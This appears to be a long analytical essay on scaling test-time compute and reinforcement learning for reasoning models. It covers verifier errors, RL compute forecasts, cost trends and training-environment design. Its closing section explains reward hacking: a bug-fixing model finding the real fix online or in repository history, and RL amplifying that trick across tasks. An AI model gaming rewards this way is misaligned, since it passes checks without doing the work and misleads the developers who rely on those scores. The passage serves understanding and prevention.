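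More attempts can do harm here because models solve the easy tasks early, leaving later attempts mostly for hard tasks, where a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong. The point at which the harm outweighs the benefit depends heavily on the penalty, and some model families could make many more attempts before reaching it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the original tests covered unusually little.

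Newer models still lose many right answers at the selection stage. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, the strongest of the 20 configurations, a Qwen3 model, was right on 75.6% of single attempts and produced at least one right answer in 80 attempts on 91.7% of problems. Voting reached only 78.3%. When the researchers instead picked the answer whose words the model had rated most probable on average, accuracy fell to 65.8% as the pool grew to 80 answers, so the extra compute left accuracy about ten points below that of a single attempt.

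The same researchers ran Qwen3.6 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on 186 newer competition problems and had Qwen3.6 grade each answer without seeing the solution. When the highest-graded answer was chosen, the systems scored 8 to 16 points below pass@80, the share of problems for which at least one of 80 answers is correct.

Sometimes none of the sampled answers is right. At high effort, gpt-oss attempted 3,600 multiple-choice questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, 80 times each and never answered 650 of them correctly. Random guessing would almost certainly have produced the right option at least once in 80 tries. The model evidently assigned high probability to wrong options on those questions, and further sampling mostly repeats the answers a model already finds most probable.

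How a system selects an answer can matter more than how many it generates. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had five low-cost models each write three programs per task for 100 programming tasks, which gave 500 pools of three programs. At least one program was correct in 457 pools, but when the model that wrote the programs also chose among them, it submitted a correct one in only 376. It often failed because it returned no usable choice.

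Keeping the first available program whenever the judge failed raised the total to 437. Keeping the program that passed the most public examples in each task raised it to 453 and cost less than using the judge. These examples were a much better guide than the tests in Stroebl and colleagues' experiment. Based on the formula, one reason may be that newer models write correct programs so often that a few false acceptances do little damage.

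### Exact checking

The last column of the table describes a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. In formal mathematics, a proof checker, which is a program that confirms each step of a proof follows from the rules, comes close to this. If the checker sometimes rejects a correct proof or fails to finish checking it, the system can sample more proofs until the checker accepts one.

Similar checking is possible for software if a model writes a program together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. *WybeCoder* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude 4.5 models on this task. Performance showed no sign of a plateau over several orders of magnitude of test-time compute. With a fixed amount of compute, it usually worked best to split it into separate attempts of 6 to 16 turns each.

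These results show that the early plateaus in other experiments come partly from weak verification. But a proof only establishes that a program meets its specification, so if the specification leaves out a requirement, a proved program can still do the wrong thing. Exact checking also doesn't make correct proofs more common. If a model finds one in a million attempts, the system still needs about a million attempts.

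### When longer answers are worse

Selection errors affect systems that sample many answers. Even when a model gives only one answer, longer reasoning can lead it to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to expose this problem. They compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model for a larger or smaller reasoning budget. In the natural version, they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning a budget and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones.

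In one task, models had to say how many fruits they had when given, for example, an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probability statements. The answer was always 2. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time, but its accuracy dropped to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distracting statements in the natural version, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. When the distraction was computer code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80%.

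OpenAI's o3 was steadier on these questions but had trouble with ones that resembled famous puzzles. One question mentioned that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often treated this as the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. Adding distractions made o3 more accurate, apparently because they hid the resemblance.

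In another task, the models predicted 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, but with more reasoning Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many linked clues, Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse on their longer answers when they chose how long to reason. Results were mixed when the reasoning length was controlled.

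The natural version is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has already made a mistake may write more as it tries to recover, so the error could be causing the length. The controlled version handles this problem better, and R1's steep fall on the fruit questions didn't appear there. Gema and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed high with long reasoning on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K. Their results therefore show that longer reasoning doesn't always raise accuracy, which may matter in practice because real prompts often contain irrelevant material.

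Later work has found related problems in other settings. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that models tend to spend too long on simple problems and not long enough on complex ones. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning did not reliably help with questions that depend on knowing facts. This is unsurprising, since a model usually can't deduce a fact it never learned.

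The evidence on Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that sampling several answers and taking a vote lowered the model's accuracy by 3.7%, and that the model then failed 23% of the easy problems it had solved with a single sample. The paper attributes this to the model second-guessing itself, but in an ordinary vote the model generates each sample without access to the others, so it can't reconsider an answer from another sample. It may also have solved some of that 23% by luck the first time.

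Yang and colleagues provide a clearer example in a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They gave it 160 tasks in simulated apps and had it review its progress after every two steps. It completed 55 tasks, compared with 78 without the reviews. On 60 maths problems, a round of self-criticism and revision raised its score slightly, from 46 to 48. A model can return to its first answer to a maths problem, but it may not be able to undo an action in an app.

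They also give a condition for when revision helps. If p is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils, revision raises accuracy only when p is below r / (r + d). Suppose revision repairs 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. It then helps a model that starts below 67% accuracy and harms one that starts above it. Stronger models have more right answers to lose, so reviewing every answer can hurt them even if they rarely spoil one.

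Newer models therefore still have trouble with selection and revision. These experiments don't repeat the distractor questions, so they don't show whether newer models have overcome that weakness.

### How much of the gain from RL comes from longer answers?

RL makes a model better at reasoning and also teaches it to reason for longer, so a higher score after RL could come from either. Ord argues that most of the early gains came from longer reasoning. His main evidence is a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was probably its base model.

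He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it used, drew a line through them, and looked at how far below that line the older model fell. He credits this gap, which is the reasoning model's advantage at the same length, to RL training. He credits the rest of the improvement to longer answers, which used up to about 30 times as many tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
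|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

If this is typical, much of the progress has to be paid for each time someone uses the model. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but an answer that uses 30 times as many tokens costs about 30 times as much.

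Epoch AI, whose data Ord used, had reached a more even split. It estimated that an ordinary model would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match a reasoning model, with a range from 1 to 100 times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed about half of this gain with its extended thinking switched off, so Epoch AI credited that half to training and the other half to test-time compute.

The two estimates differ partly because Epoch AI attributes the benefit of extra tokens outside extended thinking to training, while Ord attributes it to longer answers. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 30 points for each tenfold increase, doubling the tokens adds about 9 points and tripling them adds about 14, which is more than the total gain Ord attributes to training on the AIME questions.

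Both estimates rest on one pair of models, and Anthropic has not confirmed that the older one was the base for the newer one. If the newer model also had other improvements, the equal-length gain from RL alone would be even smaller, which would favour Ord's argument. More fundamentally, the two causes work together. Ord accepts that RL taught the model to make good use of long answers, and the comparison gives no evidence that the older model would have gained as much from 30 times the tokens. His division is therefore more useful for working out who pays for the compute, and when, than for deciding whether training mattered.

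Newer models have done better than older ones with the same number of tokens, which the search explanation predicts should not happen. Ord reads OpenAI's graphs as showing that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, and GPT-5 about a third as many as o3. According to *Exstill* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with 76% fewer output tokens. These comparisons include every change between the models, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from RL.

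Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether rising spending explains the growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It excluded models that cost too much relative to human labour, and the length still doubled about every three months, even under strict cost limits. It noted that models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, which would make them look cheaper than they would be on typical work.

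### The falling price of a score

Customers now often choose how much test-time compute to buy. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a range of effort settings, and OpenAI charges the same rate for reasoning tokens as for the visible answer, so in practice the limit on search is often how much the customer will pay for another point of accuracy.

That limit moves quickly because prices are falling. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series reached it for about 30 cents a question. Less than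 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for about 0.04 cents.

If the cost falls 13-fold a year, a customer could afford a score that now costs 100 times their budget in a little under two years. But *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, reports from the same study that the cost falls by 66% per quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reaches a score, and by only 32% per quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later.

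Earlier estimates differed even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that put the yearly fall at about 24-fold on the MATH-500 benchmark and 3-fold on AIME 2024.

Epoch AI's calculation assumes that customers always switch to the cheapest suitable model, which few do. Developers may also train their models for these tests, and a model that reaches a benchmark score cheaply may not do useful work cheaply. Even so, a method that is too expensive for anyone to use today may be affordable in a year or two.

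The estimate covers scores that some model has already reached, and it counts both lower token prices and models that need fewer tokens. It therefore can't show that using the old model with more search would have become cheap. A newer, better model is often the cheapest way to reach a score that was expensive a year earlier.

### A better model or more attempts

Developers can often substitute training for search. In Jones's Hex experiments, increasing training compute tenfold cut the search needed to play equally well by a factor of about 15, until no search was left. He had expected much less search compute to replace a given amount of training. His explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

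*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* found that a small language model with extra test-time compute could beat a model 14 times larger when both used the same total computation, but only on problems the small model already solved some of the time.

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models distilled from R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on simple tasks that can be made arbitrarily long, such as adding a list of numbers. The chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially as the list grew. Larger models could handle longer lists, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the number of parameters let a model add a list about 1.6 times as long. The larger models didn't use noticeably fewer tokens to reach their answers.

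For a rough comparison of search with model size, suppose that success falls exponentially with length, that a perfect verifier identifies the right answer, and that a model twice the size uses twice the compute per attempt. The table gives the average number of attempts until the first success and excludes training compute.

| Smaller model's success rate | Attempts by the smaller model | Attempts by a model twice the size | Cost of the larger model, in smaller-model attempts |
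|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 14% | 7.4 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 0.7% | 148 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.005% | 22,000 | 490 | 980 |

The smaller model is cheaper only while it succeeds on more than about one attempt in six. Below that rate, the larger model's advantage grows quickly. The task in the last row is ten times as long as the one in the first, but the smaller model needs about 8,000 times as many attempts. Real tasks won't match these numbers exactly, but the larger model should gain a similar advantage wherever errors accumulate over a long task.

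A developer who knows that customers will sample many answers can plan for it during training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose the number of parameters N, training tokens D and samples k together. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and sampling takes about 2 × N × k for each token position. One sample from a model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes as much compute as ten samples of the same length from one with 7 billion.

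They extended a standard formula for a model's prediction error by adding a term for repeated sampling:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

E is the error that remains however large everything else becomes, and the other letters are constants estimated from experiments. The last three terms shrink separately as the model, its training text and the number of samples grow, so more samples can't remove the error that comes from a small model or too little training text.

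Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 small models. When they included the compute used for sampling, the best model was much smaller and trained on far more text than the usual guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter recommends. They then trained some models this way, and these did better than conventionally trained ones with the same sampling budget, both before and after fine-tuning. However, all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and pass@k doesn't measure whether a correct answer can be picked out from the samples.

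Their result also suggests that search can add to the demand for human writing. With a fixed amount of training compute, a model a tenth of the size can train on ten times as much text, so a laboratory that plans to sample repeatedly from a small model may need more pretraining text.

At actual prices, using a better model once is often a better choice than making several attempts with a low-cost one. Yang and colleagues compared their five low-cost models with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. On maths, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with three attempts and a judge solved 52 of 60 problems at about 18 cents each, while Opus solved 57 at about 10 cents each. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, about half as high, Flash cost slightly less than Opus but was still less accurate. On the app tasks, Opus completed 148 of 160, and the best low-cost configuration completed 82. In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100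 tasks in a single attempt for about a cent each, so search could have solved at most one more.

In practice, search alone can't scale indefinitely. With an imperfect verifier, accuracy reaches a ceiling that more attempts don't raise. With a perfect one, a system can keep solving harder problems, but the number of attempts needed grows so fast with difficulty that even a 13-fold yearly fall in cost allows only a modest increase in difficulty. In the example above, each attempt at a task of the first row's length succeeds 37% of the time, so 13 times as many attempts extend the feasible task by only about two and a half such lengths. A better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed, so every later search needs fewer attempts.

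## How far can reinforcement learning be scaled?

How long laboratories can keep improving models with RL depends partly on how much compute it takes, and they started by using very little. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training that model took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one AI chip). Post-training, the fine-tuning and RL that follow pretraining, took 5,000 of them, or less than 0.2%. Using ten times as much RL would have increased the total by less than 2%.

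### Epoch AI's forecast

In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long RL compute could keep growing so quickly. A graph from o3's launch showed that OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1. Epoch AI took this to mean RL compute alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the graph scored around 25% on AIME with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little total training could hardly have done that. The two models were released about four months apart, while compute for the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year.

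OpenAI hadn't said how much compute o1's RL took, so Epoch AI used R1 as a guide. It estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 operations, and that the largest training runs of any kind took more than 10^26. If RL compute grew tenfold every 3 to 5 months, it would go from 10^24 to 10^26 in 6 to 10 months. The largest runs would also grow in that time, so RL would take 7 to 13 months to catch up, which would happen between December 2025 and June 2026. After that, RL compute would grow fourfold a year, and each further tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

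The estimate of 6 × 10^23 operations for R1 was probably too high. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) gives the RL stage of R1-Zero as 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. To reach the estimate in that time, each chip would have had to perform about 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second. Epoch AI gives the top speed of a similar chip as about 10^15 at the usual precision, and large training runs tend to reach only 30–40% of the top speed. A figure near 10^23 is more likely for R1-Zero, though R1 itself went through further RL. Starting from this lower figure would delay the meeting point by a few months.

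Epoch AI also said that RL scaling could stop sooner if suitable problems run short, if the training doesn't carry over to subjects without clear answers, or if laboratories need many costly experiments for each successful run. It has since found that final training runs account for only a small share of research compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Developing a new reasoning model may therefore take far more compute than its final training run.

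### What companies have disclosed

xAI's RL compute caught up with its pretraining compute within two months of the forecast. Ord reproduces a chart from the July 2025 launch of Grok 4, in which the bar for RL compute is about as large as the bar for pretraining.

The clearest written statement on how far RL has been scaled is *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. It describes a coding model built on the same pretrained model as its predecessor but given 20 times as much RL. Its post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. However, Cursor didn't give the base model's size, and a modest model's pretraining compute is much easier to exceed than a frontier model's.

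OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published comparable figures. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in June 2025 that laboratories still spent little on RL compared with pretraining. That November, Ord guessed that the three companies were not yet spending as much on RL as on pretraining, but were probably close. SemiAnalysis later wrote that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement came from post-training without a new pretraining run, but that doesn't show how much compute the post-training used.

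Epoch AI was therefore right that RL compute would catch up at two companies, and plausibly right about the rest. Nobody outside the largest laboratories can check whether growth in their RL compute then slowed to the growth rate of training compute overall, but the arithmetic gives them a strong reason to slow down. In the table, pretraining compute is set to 1.

| RL compute before | Total training compute before | Total after ten times as much RL | Increase in total |
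|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A company in the first row needs little extra compute for its tenfold increase, while one in the third row needs more than five times as much compute for the whole training process. Cursor seems to have reached the stage where further scaling requires a large increase in total compute. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, it is working with SpaceXAI to train its next model from scratch with ten times as much total compute.

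### The S-shaped curve

Whether more RL is worth that price depends on how performance grows with compute. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, and they tested it every 100 steps on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

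R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of RL compute, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the asymptote, the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and the exponent B sets how steep the curve is around that point. The table shows R(C) for a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%.

| Compute | Success rate if B = 1 | Success rate if B = 2 |
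|---|---|---|
| A tenth of C_mid | 24% | 20% |
| Half of C_mid | 33% | 28% |
| C_mid | 40% | 40% |
| Twice C_mid | 47% | 52% |
| Ten times C_mid | 56% | 60% |

Developers can use the curve to predict the result of a long run from a short one. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run and predicted the next 50,000. The model's scores followed the prediction closely. That run used as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's RL, on faster chips.

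The curve also shows whether a change raises the ceiling or only helps the model reach it sooner. Short comparisons can mislead because a method can look better in a short run and still have a lower ceiling.

| Mainly raised the ceiling | Mainly changed the speed |
|---|---|
| A different formula for turning rewards into updates | Generating new attempts while training on earlier ones |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | How training averages the updates from different attempts |
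| Room for 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | How training scales the advantages |
| Larger batches of problems | Penalties for long answers |
| A larger model | |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed progress at first but led to better results later. The larger Llama 4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

The arithmetic fix shows that a ceiling can have little to do with what the model could learn. Developers usually generate attempts with one program and train on them with another, and tiny rounding differences make the two programs compute different probabilities for the same token. RL is very sensitive to these differences, and more precise arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%.

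Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Reversing a choice now hardly moved the ceiling and mostly affected how fast the model approached it. Even the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Llama 4 Scout. The choices evidently overlap, so one can make up for another's absence, and the left-hand column of the table depends on the rest of the recipe.

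The formula also applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems. In these runs, more compute meant more passes over the same maths problems. So A describes what one model can learn from one set of problems with one recipe, and changing any of the three gives a new curve.

Plateaus are also hard to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to two runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two fits were nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. When the runs were extended to step 350, almost doubling the compute, the model trained on maths alone stayed close to the straight line, while the model trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both fits predicted maths scores better than coding and planning scores.

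The same caution applies to companies' own curves. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows success rates rising in a straight line on such a scale, both for a single attempt and for at least one success in 16 attempts, with smooth gains on tasks outside the training set. Cursor reports that Composer 1.5 kept improving as RL grew. Performance had not yet levelled off in these runs, but the middle of an S-curve also looks straight, so it could still level off with more RL.

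### Ord's price for further gains

Ord thinks scaling RL much further will soon be too expensive. In one of OpenAI's graphs, 100 times as much RL training raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%. In a second graph, covering o1 and o3, the score rose from 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase. Each tenfold increase in RL training therefore raised the score by about 15 points, half the gain Ord found for a tenfold increase in test-time compute.

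Each new generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Ord estimates that matching the resulting improvement would take about 1,000 times as much test-time compute, and therefore about 1,000,000 times as much RL compute. To get that gain from RL, starting from Grok 4, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips in its data centre with five data centres of the same size. Ord expects perhaps one or two more jumps from RL, of 10 or 100 times, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

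Ord's estimate of a millionfold increase in RL is uncertain because he multiplies one rough estimate by another. Jones's Hex experiments are one of his sources for converting pretraining into test-time compute, but in those experiments each tenfold increase in training was worth 15 times as much search, so a hundredfold increase would be worth only about 225 times as much. By Ord's reasoning, that would correspond to about 50,000 times as much RL. This is still far more than anyone could afford, so his conclusion holds if his conversion between RL and test-time compute is right.

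Epoch AI agrees with much of Ord's analysis but points out that the data on RL is thin, and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since o1 and o3. Ord's RL slope comes from one company's results on one kind of maths exam. The ScaleRL experiments showed that a better training recipe shifts the whole curve of score against compute, so a later laboratory may need far less compute to reach the same score.

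Longer answers may also explain part of the poor slope. Models write longer attempts as RL proceeds, so each attempt takes more compute. If the average length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, ten times as many steps take 100 times as much compute. A score that rises with the logarithm of the steps then rises only half as fast with the logarithm of compute. That would reproduce Ord's factor of two, but only while answers kept getting longer. Meta already penalises long reasoning during RL, and on AIME its model for a while solved problems with far fewer tokens before its answers lengthened again.

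### How much an attempt can teach

Ord also gives a more basic reason for expecting RL to be expensive. When a verifier only says whether an attempt passed, it gives the model at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information is:

bits = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The outcome of an attempt with success probability p provides 1 bit of information when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.01 bits at 0.1%. A model that nearly always fails therefore learns little from another failure. The length of the attempt doesn't affect the amount of information, so an attempt of 100,000 tokens provides no more than one of 100. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

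By DeepSeek's figures, R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts during training. Their pass-or-fail results carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 53 bits per GPU-hour. Pretraining its base model took 2.664 million GPU-hours and covered 14.8 trillion tokens. If each token taught the model only one bit, pretraining provided about 5.6 million bits per GPU-hour, roughly 100,000 times as many as reinforcement learning.

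The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar argument but emphasizes the success rate more. He says RL is least informative early in training, when the model rarely succeeds and has the most to learn.

But those 0.7 megabytes raised R1-Zero's AIME score about fivefold, so the number of bits is a poor measure of how much a model improves. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is wording and facts irrelevant to a maths problem, whereas every bit from the verifier is about whether the model's reasoning worked.

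A few bits can also improve a model a lot if it only has to choose among methods it already knows. Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort the solutions to 240 questions by basic approach. With 16 attempts per question, the base model used 3.24 distinct approaches on average and the RL model 2.66. Picking one approach out of four takes two bits. Learning a large body of new facts takes far more, so the information argument is strongest when a task needs something the model didn't learn in pretraining.

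Developers can also raise the information per attempt by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time, or by giving feedback on particular steps. Cursor gave feedback on particular steps for Composer 2.5, because its attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and it is hard to tell from a single final score which decision helped. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, Cursor inserts a hint at that point listing the real tools. It then trains the model to make the same choices without the hint as it does with it. This lets Cursor correct a single mistake among hundreds of tool calls.

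### Can compute make up for a bad verifier?

The information argument assumes that the verifier is right. If it makes mistakes, a laboratory might hope to average them out by sampling more attempts. Suppose the verifier rejects a share p of right answers and accepts a share x of wrong ones. Right answers then earn a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p, and wrong ones with probability x, so the difference in average reward falls from 1 to 1 − p − x. The difference is 0.4 when both error rates are 30%, and zero when both are 50%, at which point the reward no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A theoretical paper, *Rate or Fate?* (2026), predicts that as long as the difference stays above zero, noise slows learning but doesn't change the level of performance the model eventually reaches.

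In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether more compute can make up for a faulty verifier. They used GSM8K and two Qwen models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They flipped the verifier's verdicts at random, with error rates from 0 to 50%, gave the model 8, 16 or 32 attempts per problem, and fitted an equation to the results. For the larger model, each doubling of the attempts added about 3.4 points of accuracy, so going from 8 to 32 added about 7. Marking 40% of right answers wrong and 40% of wrong answers right lowered accuracy by about 18 points. They concluded that compute can't replace a good verifier.

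The paper's appendix supports the milder conclusion that compute can make up for some verifier noise, but inefficiently. The larger model did better with 64 attempts per problem and a verifier that was wrong 30% of the time than with 4 attempts and a perfect verifier, but this took 16 times as many attempts.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that rejecting right answers does more harm than accepting wrong ones, but their equation gives this little support. For the larger model, it predicts that a 30% rate of either error alone would raise accuracy by about eight points. That may be a side effect of fitting a simple curve to only one training run per configuration.

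Random errors are also the easiest kind to average out. But a wrong answer in an answer key rewards the same mistake every time, so more attempts reinforce it. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), five newer algorithms did no better than plain GRPO on data with wrong labels. On AIME, training on the noisy data began to collapse after 400 steps, while a model trained on clean data kept improving.

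The damage also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen and Llama models respond differently to scarce data and noisy rewards, but further pretraining on mathematics makes Llama behave much more like Qwen. Good pretraining can therefore partly make up for weak supervision, which helps explain why experiments with different models disagree.

### Compute, algorithms or tasks

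When gains from RL have levelled off in published experiments, more of the same training has seldom been the best way to resume progress, but a better algorithm sometimes has been. *DeepSearch* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was gaining little from longer RL. Adding tree search to training made the model explore solutions more systematically and learn faster. This was at a far smaller scale than DeepSeek's failed attempt at tree search.

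The problems themselves can also set the limit. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to find the best way to divide a fixed budget of attempts:

total attempts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × training steps

With 32 problems per batch, a budget of a million attempts allows about 1,950 steps at 16 attempts per problem, or about 60 steps at 512. With a small budget, few attempts per problem and many steps worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts per problem rose and then leveled off. On problems that the model solved 30–60% of the time at the start, this number leveled off at around 512, although the experiments went up to 2,048. On hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time, it leveled off earlier, because most of the extra attempts went to problems that the model never solved.

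The extra attempts mainly made the model more reliable on the easier set of problems, while on the hard set they helped it find rare solutions. Training only on problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row made it lose the ability to solve easier ones. Mixing in easier problems largely prevented this.

With 6,000 training problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts per problem. With only 500 problems, it peaked at 256 attempts. Spending more compute on additional attempts made the model worse on new problems because it overfit, or learned the training set too closely, so the developer needed more problems to improve it further.

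The measured plateaus therefore come mostly from the training recipe, the base model and the problems. Going further takes more compute, and the cost has risen steeply since RL caught up with pretraining. That cost also depends on the base model. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better pretraining led to better RL results, so a laboratory with a fixed budget has to divide it between the two.

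Reinforcement learning also needs a supply of harder problems as the model improves. When Composer 2.5 began to get most of its training problems right, Cursor selected and generated harder ones as the run went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. Computers can produce such tasks in bulk when an outside check, such as running code, determines whether an answer is right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) argues that such checks stay reliable as the model improves and don't depend on human labelling, whereas rewards based on a model's own judgement are limited by what it already knows.

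## Which human inputs are still scarce?

R1-Zero learned to reason without people writing out the reasoning for it, but people still made most of its questions, answer keys and tests. Human data could therefore still limit reasoning models, but the scarce inputs would be suitable tasks, reliable ways to score them, and expert judgement for work that no test or answer key can score, rather than written reasoning.

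DeepSeek's RL recipe partly supports this, since it uses hard questions and a reliable verifier. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that tasks like writing lacked such a verifier, so DeepSeek had people annotate examples for supervised fine-tuning and ran RL on these tasks for only a few hundred steps. DeepSeek used rewards from model judges only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage, to give the model less time to learn to exploit them.

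A verifier can also be reliable but slow. Testing a change to a large program takes a long time, so DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek-V3. Labs have since made software one of the main areas for RL, so the shortage of fast verifiers was at least partly an engineering problem.

### Building one software task

Suppose a company wants to train a model to fix bugs. It finds a bug that programmers have already fixed, such as a calendar program skipping 29 February, and copies the code from just before the fix. It puts the copy in a container, a sealed package with the operating system and tools the program needs, and writes a prompt describing the bug.

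The company then chooses two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the faulty code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second group already pass and should keep passing, so they can catch a calendar fix that breaks something else. The model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it ends its attempt. The grader then runs both groups and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The model makes many attempts, each from a fresh copy, and the training procedure compares their rewards.

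Computers can do most of this work, but it is harder to make sure that a high score means the model fixed the bug. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, asked 18 people at companies that build or use RL environments about their work. The quality they mentioned most consistently was resistance to reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. In the calendar example, the model might find the programmers' fix online, or in the repository's later history if the copy still includes it.

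RL can spread such a trick quickly. Suppose the model tries to fix the bug honestly in 99% of attempts and succeeds in 5% of those, while in the other 1% it looks up the fix and always passes. The average reward is about 0.06. A cheating attempt earns 0.94 more than that, while honest attempts on average earn slightly less. Training therefore makes cheating more likely, and the same trick may work on thousands of other tasks.

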